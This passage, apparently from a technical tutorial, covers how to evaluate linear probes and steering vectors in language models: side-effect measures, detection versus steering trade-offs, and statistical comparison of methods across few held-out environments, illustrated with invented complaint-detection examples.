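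Both versions shift the pair equally far towards "mother", but the leaky one also moves probability to "friend". This is why Park and colleagues compare methods at the same target probability. They also measure how much the ranking of the other words changes, because it can change substantially while the divergence stays low.

Park and colleagues used these measures to test a method called dual steering. Ordinary steering adds the probe's weights to the activation. Dual steering adds them to the average output vector of the words the model expects, then looks for an activation that produces this new average. They prove that, for a given probe score, this keeps the model's output distribution as close as possible to the original. In tests with Gemma-3-4B and an image-text model, dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better than ordinary steering. The theory covers only the final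 layer, but people often steer at intermediate ones. It also assumes that a given probe score always corresponds to the same probability of the concept, which they caution is not guaranteed away from the training data.

Word pairs are hard to define for a concept such as complaint. The evaluator can instead use prompts unrelated to complaints and compute the divergence between the model's full next-word distributions with and without the intervention. These prompts should come from both the training and held-out environments, since any damage the intervention causes may also depend on context.

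A small change in the next word can still grow over a long response, so the evaluator should also generate full responses. Perplexity under the unsteered model is a quick measure of fluency, but repetitive text can have low perplexity, so raters or a judge model should also check coherence. To test other abilities, the evaluator can compare the model's accuracy on a fixed set of unrelated questions with and without steering. Multiple-choice steering tests cannot replace these checks because they score only a single answer token, so a model could pass by answering "A" correctly even if it then produced nonsense.

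### Random directions and model judges

For the random-direction baseline, the evaluator draws, say, 99 random directions, rescales each to the length of αv, and adds each one separately at the same layer and token positions. If the real direction were no better than random, it would have a 1% chance of having a larger effect than all 99.

The share of examples that move the wrong way (anti-steerable examples) should also be compared with the share for random directions. Random directions average 50% if the strengths are symmetric around zero, because reversing a direction then reverses the sign of every slope. Method B's 35% in training is therefore closer to the random average than to Method A's 5%. A single random direction can be far from 50% because it may push most examples the same way, so the comparison needs more than a handful of random directions.

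Random directions are a lenient control because, in a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, including the ones the model uses. A stricter control is to refit the direction after shuffling the labels within each style, as for detection. In the complaint example with 90% agreement, this gives the direction (1.28, 3.2), whose cosine similarity with the real difference of means is 0.98. If the shuffled-label direction steers almost as well as the real one, the evaluator can't attribute the effect to the concept of a complaint.

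Free-form responses usually need a model judge, and the judge needs testing too. Fan and colleagues had three people label 600 randomly chosen responses and compared their labels with those of the judge, GPT-5-nano. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83. They also ran the judge on unsteered responses and excluded prompt-concept pairs that already counted as successes. Otherwise, steering would look effective in environments where the model often shows the concept without it.

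A judge can agree well with human raters overall and still be less accurate in one environment. Suppose steering succeeds on 30% of prompts in both environments, and the judge correctly passes 90% of successes. In the training environment it also wrongly passes 5% of failures, so it reports a success rate of 30.5%. In the new environment it wrongly passes 20% of failures and reports 41%. Steering would appear to work better in the new environment, although only the judge's error rate had changed. The human sample should therefore cover every environment and method, with the labels hidden from the raters, and the evaluator should report the judge's error rates for each.

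## Whether the direction that detects best also steers best

Testing detection takes much less compute than testing steering, because it needs only stored activations and labels, while steering requires running the model again at every strength. But several comparisons show that a good detection score doesn't imply good steering, and a change of context can affect the two differently.

### Why the two jobs favour different directions

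Suppose complaints differ from other messages in two coordinates, one that tracks whether the message describes a fault and one that tracks anger. Both average 2 higher in complaints, so the difference of means is (2, 2). Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for the fault coordinate and 3 for the anger coordinate. Anger varies more because some people complain calmly and others are angry without complaining.

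A detector should give anger less weight because an angry tone is weak evidence of a complaint. If the noise in the two coordinates is normal and independent, the best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its mean difference divided by its within-class variance. The weights are then (2/1, 2/9), or about (2, 0.22), and the AUROC is 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the difference of means.

The effect of steering depends on how the model's later layers respond to the change in the activation. Steering doesn't require distinguishing individual messages. The table shows the effect of a step of length 1 for three ways the later layers might respond.

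| Later layers respond to (invented) | Best classifier direction | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Fault only | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Fault and anger equally | 1.10 | 1.41 |
| Anger only | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The AUROCs are the same in all three rows, so labelled activations alone can't tell us which direction will steer better.

A classifier can even give weight to a coordinate unrelated to the concept. Suppose the class means differ only in the first coordinate, by 2, and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best classifier direction is (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of the noise in the first and raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99. Steering along this direction would also push down the second coordinate, which is unrelated to complaints.

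### A family of directions between the two

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare a whole range of directions instead of two. Up to length, each is

w(λ) = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within the classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w(λ) points along the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the direction gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within a class. If Σ_W has an inverse, the limit is the direction that the difference of means gives after whitening, which appeared earlier as a protection against shortcuts.

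They express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the fault-and-anger example, τ is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. At λ = τ, the weight on anger is 43% of the weight on fault, compared with 11% for the best classifier and 100% for the difference of means.

The experiments tested truthfulness on answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark and sentiment on Yelp reviews, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For steering, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on neutral sentences.

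Detection peaked near τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98. At the difference of means, AUROCs fell to 0.60–0.89. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the difference of means. In a sweep over ten layers, the best steering direction was nearer the difference of means than the best detection direction was in 59 of 60 cases.

How much this matters depends on the concept and the text. The main sentiment test applied the probe to up to 120 words of a review, but steered the model on the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". A control experiment used the same texts for detection and steering. The table shows the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the effect of steering with the difference of means.

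| Concept and model | Main experiment | Same texts for both jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

In the main experiment, a sentiment probe seems to steer nearly as well as the difference of means, but most of that result disappears when detection and steering use the same texts. The 130% for Gemma is also less impressive than it looks, because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the difference of means by two-thirds. In all six cases with matched texts, the best direction for steering was still closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. An evaluator who uses different texts for detection and steering can't tell whether a disagreement between the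 two results comes from the direction or from the texts.

Much of the pattern follows if only the part of the push along the difference of means changes the model's behaviour. A direction's effect then depends on its cosine similarity with the difference of means and on how hard it can push within the side-effect limit. The probe directions had cosines of only 0.25–0.46, and the limit let them push only 1.3–1.5 times as hard as the difference of means. Steering curves calculated this way closely matched the shape of the measured ones, with correlations of 0.91–1.00, but underestimated the effect of the intermediate directions for sentiment.

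Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from each model to the other two, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept. AUROC exaggerates the gap because, near 1, it falls only slightly even when the classes become much less separable. Measured by d′, the probes kept 65–79%, which was still a larger share than steering kept in 9 of the 12 cases. The cases all come from the same three models, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests, but they suggest that good transfer in detection is weak evidence of good transfer in steering.

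### How the ranking changes in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods on both detection and steering for 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The positive examples were responses that a larger language model wrote to express each concept, and the negatives were ordinary responses from the model under test. Each method had 144 training examples per concept. The detection test had about 72 examples, including hard negatives in which a word related to the concept appears in a different sense.

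In the steering test, the model answered ten general instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. A judge model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the strength and reported the score on the other five.

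| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Rank of nine | Steering (0–2) | Rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 1 | 0.239 | 3 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 2 | 0.098 | 8 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 3 | 0.543 | 2 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 4 | 0.894 | 1 |
| Sparse-autoencoder latent, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 5 | 0.157 | 5 |
| Sparse-autoencoder latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 8 | 0.165 | 4 |

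The difference of means and the linear probe are statistically indistinguishable at detection, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high as the linear probe at steering. Across the nine methods with both scores, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only 0.33.

The two sparse-autoencoder rows give the most direct evidence on whether better detection improves steering, because they differ only in how the latent was chosen. Choosing it by AUROC on the training data raised the detection score by 0.22 but slightly lowered the steering score.

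However, the detection half of the benchmark is easy. A classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.914, so the generated texts contain plenty of surface cues. The top methods might differ more in a setting where those cues no longer indicate the concept.

### What later layers respond to depends on the context

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* breaks the effect of steering into three factors, which helps explain why it varies between contexts. For a small step v, the change in the total probability of words that express the concept is approximately

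σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

where J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. The vector r has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step changes the output. On average, differences of means had 26% more capacity than linear probes. Most of the model's sensitivity was in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions, and those directions changed with the context.

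The second factor, responsiveness, depends only on the context and the concept. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words, so it is 0.5 when q = 0.5 and about 0.03 when q = 0.001. The same direction can therefore have a much weaker effect in a context where the concept's words are unlikely, even if it is still the right direction.

The third factor, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's words over others. The 10–40% share given earlier for a direction borrowed from another context refers to this factor, and it fell below 10% in some early layers. Fixed steering vectors may still be useful, since a direction averaged over many contexts, such as a difference of means, may do better than one borrowed from a single context. But a direction's success in one context is poor evidence that it will steer well in another.

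In a separate test on 16,000 web texts, low capacity alone reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The locally fitted vector used for relative steerability can help distinguish a bad direction from an unresponsive context. If that vector also has little effect, the context may be the problem.

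### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka and Rosenbusch found a related trade-off in function and concept vectors, between the strength of a direction's effect and its stability across formats. They studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms, in four models. The prompts were open-ended questions in English or another language, or multiple-choice questions in English.

To find the attention heads for function vectors, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the relation was no longer visible. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For concept vectors, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and chose the heads whose outputs were most similar when two prompts shared a relation, regardless of the prompts' format. The two methods' top five heads did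 not overlap in any model, and their top 20 shared at most four.

The steering test used prompts that mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation, and the vector was meant to make the model follow the first relation. Before steering, the largest Llama model gave "sweet", the antonym of "salty", a probability of 2%. The table shows which word or symbol each antonym vector boosted most.

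| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | Start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice English | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts strongly affected the output, but it did so by making the opening bracket of answers such as "(b)" more likely. A test that measured only how much the output changed would have counted this as a success.

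The trade-off was much the same across the other relations and models, where concept vectors gave smaller but more consistent gains. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a concept that is already present rather than introduce it. Opiełka and Rosenbusch reported results at the best strength and number of heads for each model, so the gains may be overstated.

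### Many vectors can have the same effect

Even a steering vector that works in every test may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't identify a unique steering vector. Their proof approximates the effect of steering as αJv, where α is the strength. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

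J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ change the output equally, and infinitely many other vectors do too.

The result assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts bring out different levels of the trait, that steering can affect the output, and that a nonzero v₀ exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that such a v₀ usually exists because J often has a low effective rank, meaning that most directions have little influence on the output. Because that influence is small rather than zero, the two vectors may be only approximately equivalent in practice.

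A vector's steering effect can also change with the context, because J depends on the prompt. In an invented example, the later layers respond only to the first coordinate in the training environment, with a weight of 1, so the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) both have an effect of 1. In a new environment, the layers also respond to the second coordinate, with a weight of −0.5. The first vector still has an effect of 1, but the second has an effect of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and steers the wrong way. Steering tests in the training environment cannot distinguish the two vectors, but tests in more varied environments can.

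This result means we can't conclude that a vector is the model's own representation of a concept just because adding it changes the output as intended. Steering can still be effective, and extra constraints may still identify a unique direction. Two vectors with identical steering effects can also have very different AUROCs as probes, because adding v₀ to v changes the probe score v · h.

The experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models towards five traits, such as formality, using a difference of means, then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. The results differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the usual cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But the random vectors had length 1, and the formula for the steering vector doesn't fix its length, so the additions may have been relatively small. The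 effect sizes also compare one steered output with another, so they would be small if neither vector had much effect. In one case, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect on sentiment, as we'd expect from weak steering. Comparing both with the unsteered model would test this explanation.

### Directions that do both jobs

Some directions are good at both detection and steering. The clearest example in AxBench comes from ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to mark the tokens where a concept appears and to make the model's responses express it. Its detection score is close to the best, and its steering score is more than twice that of the difference of means. At layer 31 of the larger model, its AUROC fell to 0.869 and its steering score to 0.401.

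"Causal probes", from *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, are linear probes restricted to the directions that most affect the output. Across four models, their median improvement in steering over ordinary probes ranged from 17% to 118%, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. They often steered about as well as the difference of means.

In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images. They use a linear map to approximate the part of the model that answers a fixed question, then read a direction for each answer from the map. With 16 examples, the method averaged 73.7% accuracy on 570 yes-or-no attributes, against 69.6% for a trained probe, but the trained probe was better at naming objects (86.8% against 78.7%). De Senneville and colleagues report that their directions also steer better than earlier methods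 and need far fewer training images.

All three methods use information about how the model's later layers turn activations into outputs, which an ordinary probe is trained without. An ordinary probe can also steer well for some concepts. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying that they didn't know an answer, the probe direction was 73–100% as effective as the difference of means on questions where the models had been uncertain. These cases are a good reason to test whether one direction can both detect and steer. But they come mostly from data similar to the training data, so researchers still need to measure whether such a direction can do both in a new context.

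### Reporting both jobs for every environment

An evaluator should report detection and intervention in separate columns, with one row for each held-out environment. Both columns should use the same texts where possible, and the intervention should have a fixed strength and a fixed limit on side effects. If a method uses different directions for detection and intervention, the evaluator should choose each by its own validation score and label them.

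In the following invented example, detection is an AUROC and intervention is the share of prompts on which steering succeeds.

| Held-out environment (invented) | Method A, detection | Method A, intervention | Method B, detection | Method B, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel messages | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Formal emails | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Spanish messages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
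| **Average of both jobs** | **0.75** | | **0.78** | |

Method B has the higher average, but its steering works on only 10% of the Spanish messages. The average for that row is still 0.53 because its detection score there is excellent. Method A is the better choice for steering the model in Spanish, and Method B for detection alone.

The average is also hard to interpret because the two scales have different baselines. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5, but a useless intervention can have a success rate of zero, so a method that can neither detect nor steer could still average 0.25. A harmonic mean would penalise Method B for its failure in Spanish and rank Method A first, but it would also hide that Method B is the better detector in every environment.

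## Comparing methods when there are few environments

A comparison of probes often uses thousands of labelled messages from only a handful of environments. If the claim is about new environments, the sample size is the number of environments. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) likewise uses the number of datasets as the sample size, which can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. Ten thousand more messages from the same five environments would make the score for each one more precise but would not increase the sample size.

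### Four sources of variation

| Source of variation | Question | What to resample |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Would other messages from the same sources give the same result? | Messages within each environment, or whole customers if each wrote several |
| Environments | Would the result hold in new sources? | Whole environments, with all their messages |
| Training seeds | Would retraining give the same result? | Complete training runs |
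| Models | Would it hold for other language models? | Whole model families, if there are enough of them |

Resampling the wrong unit can make a result look much more precise than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analyzed DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage. Treating every question as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while clustering questions by passage gave 1.34.

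Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost of using few sources. A language model answered 100 maths problems, drawn either from 100 templates or from ten templates with ten variants each. Over repeated draws, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. The standard approximation is that taking m examples from each source multiplies the standard deviation by

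√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

compared with taking every example from a different source. Here ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. With Qiu's estimate of ρ = 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Probes can be just as sensitive to the choice of source. *Latent Undertow* found a large spread in results across held-out datasets. Variation across models is the hardest to sample, because few studies include more than four or five models. An evaluator can instead report each model's results separately. Testing six environments on four models gives 24 comparisons, but still only six environments.

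### Six environments, step by step

Suppose we test two methods for detecting complaints on six held-out environments, each with 1,000 complaints and 1,000 other messages.

| Held-out environment (invented) | Method A, AUROC | Method B, AUROC | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 0.92 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| Airlines | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Phone companies | 0.91 | 0.87 | +0.04 |
| Web forms | 0.87 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
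| Banks | 0.88 | 0.86 | +0.02 |
| Spanish messages | 0.74 | 0.82 | −0.08 |
| **Mean** | **0.87** | **0.85** | **+0.02** |

Both methods were tested in the same environments, so we should analyse the difference between them in each environment rather than the two columns separately. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.051, so their mean has a standard error of 0.051/√6 = 0.021. Treating the columns as independent would give a standard error of 0.028, because it ignores that both methods do worse in Spanish.

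To bootstrap over examples, we keep the six environments fixed, resample the messages within each one and recompute the mean difference. Suppose this resampling gives each environment's difference a standard error of 0.007, which is realistic for 2,000 messages. The 95% interval for the mean is 0.014 to 0.026, and Method A looks clearly better.

To bootstrap over environments, we draw six environments with replacement, average their differences, and repeat. Some draws leave out Spanish and others include it two or three times. The 95% interval is −0.022 to 0.048, which includes zero. With ten times as many messages, the interval over examples would shrink to about 0.018 to 0.022, while the interval over environments would hardly change. We can use the interval over examples to support a claim about these six sources, but we need the interval over environments for a claim about a seventh.

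Some studies resample clusters and then the items within them. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), this makes the intervals about 1.5 times as wide as treating every item as independent. In the complaint example, resampling messages within each environment as well raises the bootstrap standard error only from 0.0190 to 0.0192, because the differences between environments already include the noise from the messages.

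Even bootstrapping over environments gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few environments. In Qiu's tests, a 95% interval from resampling whole sources contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates and 53% with two software repositories. With one repository it never did, because there was nothing to resample. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) bootstraps over five datasets and cautions that its narrow intervals are not evidence of a large effective sample.

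An interval based on the t distribution accounts for the small number of environments, and here it runs from −0.034 to 0.074. It assumes the differences are roughly normal. Six values are too few to confirm this, and the Spanish result makes it doubtful, but the t interval is still the more cautious of the two.

### The smallest p-value that six environments allow

The sign test counts only how many environments each method wins. If neither method tended to win, each environment would be like a coin toss, and the probability that one of the methods would win at least five out of six would be 2 × (6 + 1)/64 = 0.22. Five wins out of six is therefore weak evidence that one method tends to win.

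A clean sweep of N environments has a two-sided p-value of

2/2ᴺ

which is 0.0625 for five environments and 0.031 for six. With five environments, no result can reach the usual 5% level. The table of critical values in Demšar's paper lists five wins out of five as significant at 5%, which matches a normal approximation but not the exact probability.

Tests that use the size of the differences have the same limit. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes one of them, the sign-flip test, in a software library for comparing models. The test assumes that each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. With six environments there are 64 patterns of signs, and 26 of them give a mean at least as far from zero as 0.02, so p = 0.41. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Demšar recommends for comparing two classifiers, replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks and gives p = 0.44.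 Both p-values are higher than the sign test's because Method A's only loss is the largest difference.

A high p-value doesn't show that the methods are equally good. If Method A were better in 80% of all environments, it would still win all six only 26% of the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard formula for the sample size needed to detect a difference δ with 80% probability at the 5% level:

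N* = (2.80 σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For σ = 0.051 and δ = 0.02, this gives 51 environments. With six, the smallest difference we could expect to detect is about 0.06, and even that is optimistic because the formula relies on a normal approximation. An evaluator can estimate σ from earlier results and do this calculation before collecting any data.

Kotawala's results show how the choice of unit affects such a calculation. Among the top ten models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small to resolve with the benchmark's 12,032 questions. That number rose to six when the calculation treated the questions as clustered by subject, with 14 subjects in all.

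### Overlapping folds and related datasets

These tests assume independent environments, but leave-one-environment-out breaks that assumption because its training sets overlap. *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020) points out that with K folds, any two training sets share (K − 2)/(K − 1) of their data, which is four-fifths for six environments of equal size. For example, five of the six probes train on the bank messages. If those messages have a quirk that suits Method A, that one source could produce five wins, which the sign test would count as independent.

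If the scores from every pair of folds had a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean over K folds would be 1 + (K − 1)ρ times as large as with independent folds. At ρ = 0.2, the mean of six folds would be only as precise as the mean of three independent ones. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses a model of this kind but cautions that one correlation may not describe all the dependence between folds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of this variance from the fold results is unbiased for every distribution.

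Despite this, we can still use leave-one-environment-out. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) studies the variance that arises because cross-validation uses each observation to train some models and test others. It proves that, for independent observations, the variance of K-fold cross-validation doesn't depend on K to a first approximation. Under reasonable conditions, leaving out one observation at a time gives the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme. If we treat each environment as one observation, the design is sound, although six observations are very few for relying on a first approximation. The p-values are still likely to be too small.

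A fixed split avoids the overlap because the evaluator fits both probes once on some environments and tests them on the others. The sign test's assumption of independence is then reasonable if the test environments are unrelated. The result applies to those two trained probes, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare if they were trained on other environments.

Related datasets should count as one environment. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) gives everything from the same repository, paper or project a single cluster label and resamples whole clusters, keeping the two models' results paired. By this rule, the nine learner corpora described earlier form at most six groups. If the hotel and airline messages came from the same travel company, we would average their differences to +0.055 and have five groups left, too few for any result to be significant at the 5% level.

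### Which summary decides the winner

| Summary of the six environments (invented) | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.87 | 0.85 | A |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 1.17 | 1.83 | A |
| Worst environment | 0.74 | 0.82 | B |
| Weighted by use, 40% Spanish | 0.83 | 0.84 | B |

The right summary depends on how people will use the probe. If we know the expected mix of messages, the most direct choice is to weight each environment's score by its share of them. Method A leads by 0.04 on average in the other five environments and trails by 0.08 in Spanish, so Method B is better if Spanish makes up more than a third of the messages.

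If we don't know how often each environment will occur, the plain mean is reasonable for related environments such as these. Demšar warns that an average means little when scores on different datasets aren't comparable, and that one total failure can outweigh fair results elsewhere. Ranking the methods within each environment and averaging the ranks avoids both problems, but a lead of 0.001 then counts as much as a lead of 0.1.

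The worst score across environments is noisy and biased downwards. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.85 in every environment, and each environment has 50 complaints and 50 other messages. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04. The lowest of six will average about 0.80, and the lowest of twenty about 0.78. Worst scores are therefore comparable only when the methods are tested on the same environments, with enough examples in each.

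Resampling environments doesn't give a reliable interval for the worst score either. About a third of the resamples leave out the worst environment, and none can include one worse than those tested. The evaluator can instead resample messages within each environment and take the lowest environment score in each resample. That interval applies only to the worst of these six environments, not to worse ones that users might encounter.

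### Seeds, layers and many methods

If the evaluator trains each probe with several seeds and keeps only the one with the lowest validation error, the comparison should be between selected probes rather than average ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does this with a bootstrap over training runs. After training each method with k seeds, we draw k runs per method with replacement, keep the run with the lowest validation error for each, and compare the two test errors. Repeating this many times gives the share of draws in which each method has the lower test error.

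In an invented example with k = 3, Method A's runs have test errors of 4%, 6% and 6%, listed from lowest to highest validation error, and all of Method B's runs have 5%. Method A is worse on average, but it wins 70% of the draws, because three runs drawn with replacement include its best run with probability 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70. For two of the leading Gemini designs, the share of draws won was 0.51, so neither was reliably better. The test sets are the same in every draw, so even a share of 1 would not show that a method wins in new environments.

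Each additional comparison adds a chance of a false positive. Holm's correction sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Chandrahas applies it to all 36 pairs of nine language models, not just the eight adjacent pairs in the ranking, because the correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator ran. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

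With few environments, correcting for multiple comparisons quickly makes significance impossible. Two comparisons require a p-value below 0.025, which is impossible with six environments. Comparing five methods with one another requires ten tests and at least nine environments, even if one method wins every time. Comparing four of them only with a baseline requires four tests and eight environments, which is one reason to decide beforehand which comparisons matter.

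An evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of layers if nested selection chooses one layer for each method without using the test environment. To compare two methods at all 40 layers, the evaluator can extend the sign-flip test. For each of the 64 sign patterns, the evaluator flips the signs of an environment's differences at all layers or at none, then records the largest absolute mean difference at any layer. The p-value is the share of patterns in which this maximum is at least as large as in the original data. Because the test accounts for the search over layers, the 5% level doesn't have to be divided by 40, and the smallest possible p-value, 0.031, is still significant.

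No correction can account for choices the evaluator makes after seeing the scores. In the complaint example, an evaluator could favor Method A by reporting the mean or Method B by reporting the worst case. Before the first test, the evaluator should therefore write down and date the groups of environments, the main score and summary, the planned comparisons, the statistical test and the number of seeds.

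### A reporting template

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters with each score, along with the paired difference, its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. The template below adapts this to environments and is filled in with the invented comparison. It should appear beside the full table of each environment's scores. An evaluator should repeat the result rows for any other score that matters, such as TPR at an FPR of 1% or steering success.

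| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Method A detects complaints better than Method B, on average, in new sources |
| Environments | 6, from 6 unrelated groups |
| Examples in each | 1,000 complaints, 1,000 other messages |
| Split and selection | Leave-one-environment-out; nested choice of layer and λ |
| Main score, fixed in advance | Mean AUROC, equal weight for each environment |
| Mean scores | A 0.87, B 0.85 |
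| Paired difference | +0.02 (standard error over environments 0.021; correlation between methods 0.89) |
| 95% interval for new environments | −0.034 to 0.074 (t distribution) |
| 95% interval for these six only | 0.014 to 0.026 (bootstrap over messages) |
| Wins and sign test | 5 of 6, p = 0.22, assuming independent folds |
| Smallest p-value possible | 0.031 |
| Worst environment | Spanish for both: A 0.74, B 0.82 |
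| Seeds | None; both fits are deterministic |
| Language models | 1 |
| Comparisons run, including unreported ones | 1 |
| Conclusion | A scores higher on average in these six sources; the data don't settle which is better in new ones |

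## Finding out why a probe fails to transfer

A low score in a held-out environment shows that a probe failed there but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, more varied training data won't help if the activations in that environment contain no trace of the concept, nor will a better direction fix a difference in how the annotators there defined it. Most of the tests below use labels from the held-out environment, so an evaluator should run them only after the main scores are final.

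| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is not readable in the new environment | Train a ceiling probe there | The ceiling probe also scores low |
| The probe used a shortcut | Refit on training data in which the suspected attribute is balanced | The transferred score rises |
| The concept takes several dimensions | Fit one probe on both environments together | It scores below the two separate probes |
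| The best layer moved | Refit on the training data at the layer that works best in the new environment | The transferred score rises |
| Only the threshold moved | Compare AUROC with the error rates at the old threshold | AUROC holds up but the error rates don't |
| The labels mean different things | Relabel samples from both environments by one definition | The transferred score rises |

### Splitting the gap with a ceiling probe

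Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on held-out data from its training environments and 0.70 in a new one, where a ceiling probe scores 0.95. The transfer gap of 0.27 then has two parts:

0.97 − 0.70 = (0.97 − 0.95) + (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.02 + 0.25

The first part, 0.02, is lost readability, because even a probe trained in the new environment can't recover it. The other 0.25 comes from using the wrong direction. Lost readability makes up 7% of the gap on this measure, but 17% when the gap is measured by d′, assuming normal scores with equal variance.

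The ceiling can be too low if the new environment has few labels, since a probe trained on 50 examples may miss a concept that one trained on 500 would detect. Plotting the ceiling against the number of training examples shows whether it is still rising.

A ceiling can also be too high, because the new environment may have shortcuts of its own. In the complaint example, the ceiling probe for the environment with 10% agreement uses formality to predict complaints. Its AUROC is 0.95, although the complaint coordinate alone gives only 0.92. A text-only baseline and a test set balanced by style can help expose this.

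A joint probe, trained on equal amounts of data from both environments, helps explain the 0.25. If it scores 0.93 in the new environment, a single direction works in both environments almost as well as two separate ones, but the original training data was not enough to identify it. The table compares four invented cases.

| Cause (invented) | AUROC in training | Ceiling | Transferred | Joint probe in the new environment |
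|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style correlation reverses | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Concept moves to another coordinate | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Concept is not readable | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the threshold moves | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the second case, the concept lies along (1, 0) in one environment and (0, 1) in the other. The joint probe uses (1, 1), which works in both but picks up noise from the irrelevant coordinate in each. Real activations have thousands of coordinates and often separate the classes widely, so a joint probe may combine two unrelated directions with almost no loss. A high joint score therefore doesn't prove that the two environments share a concept, though a low score is good evidence that one direction isn't enough.

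### Threshold, scale, layer and shortcut

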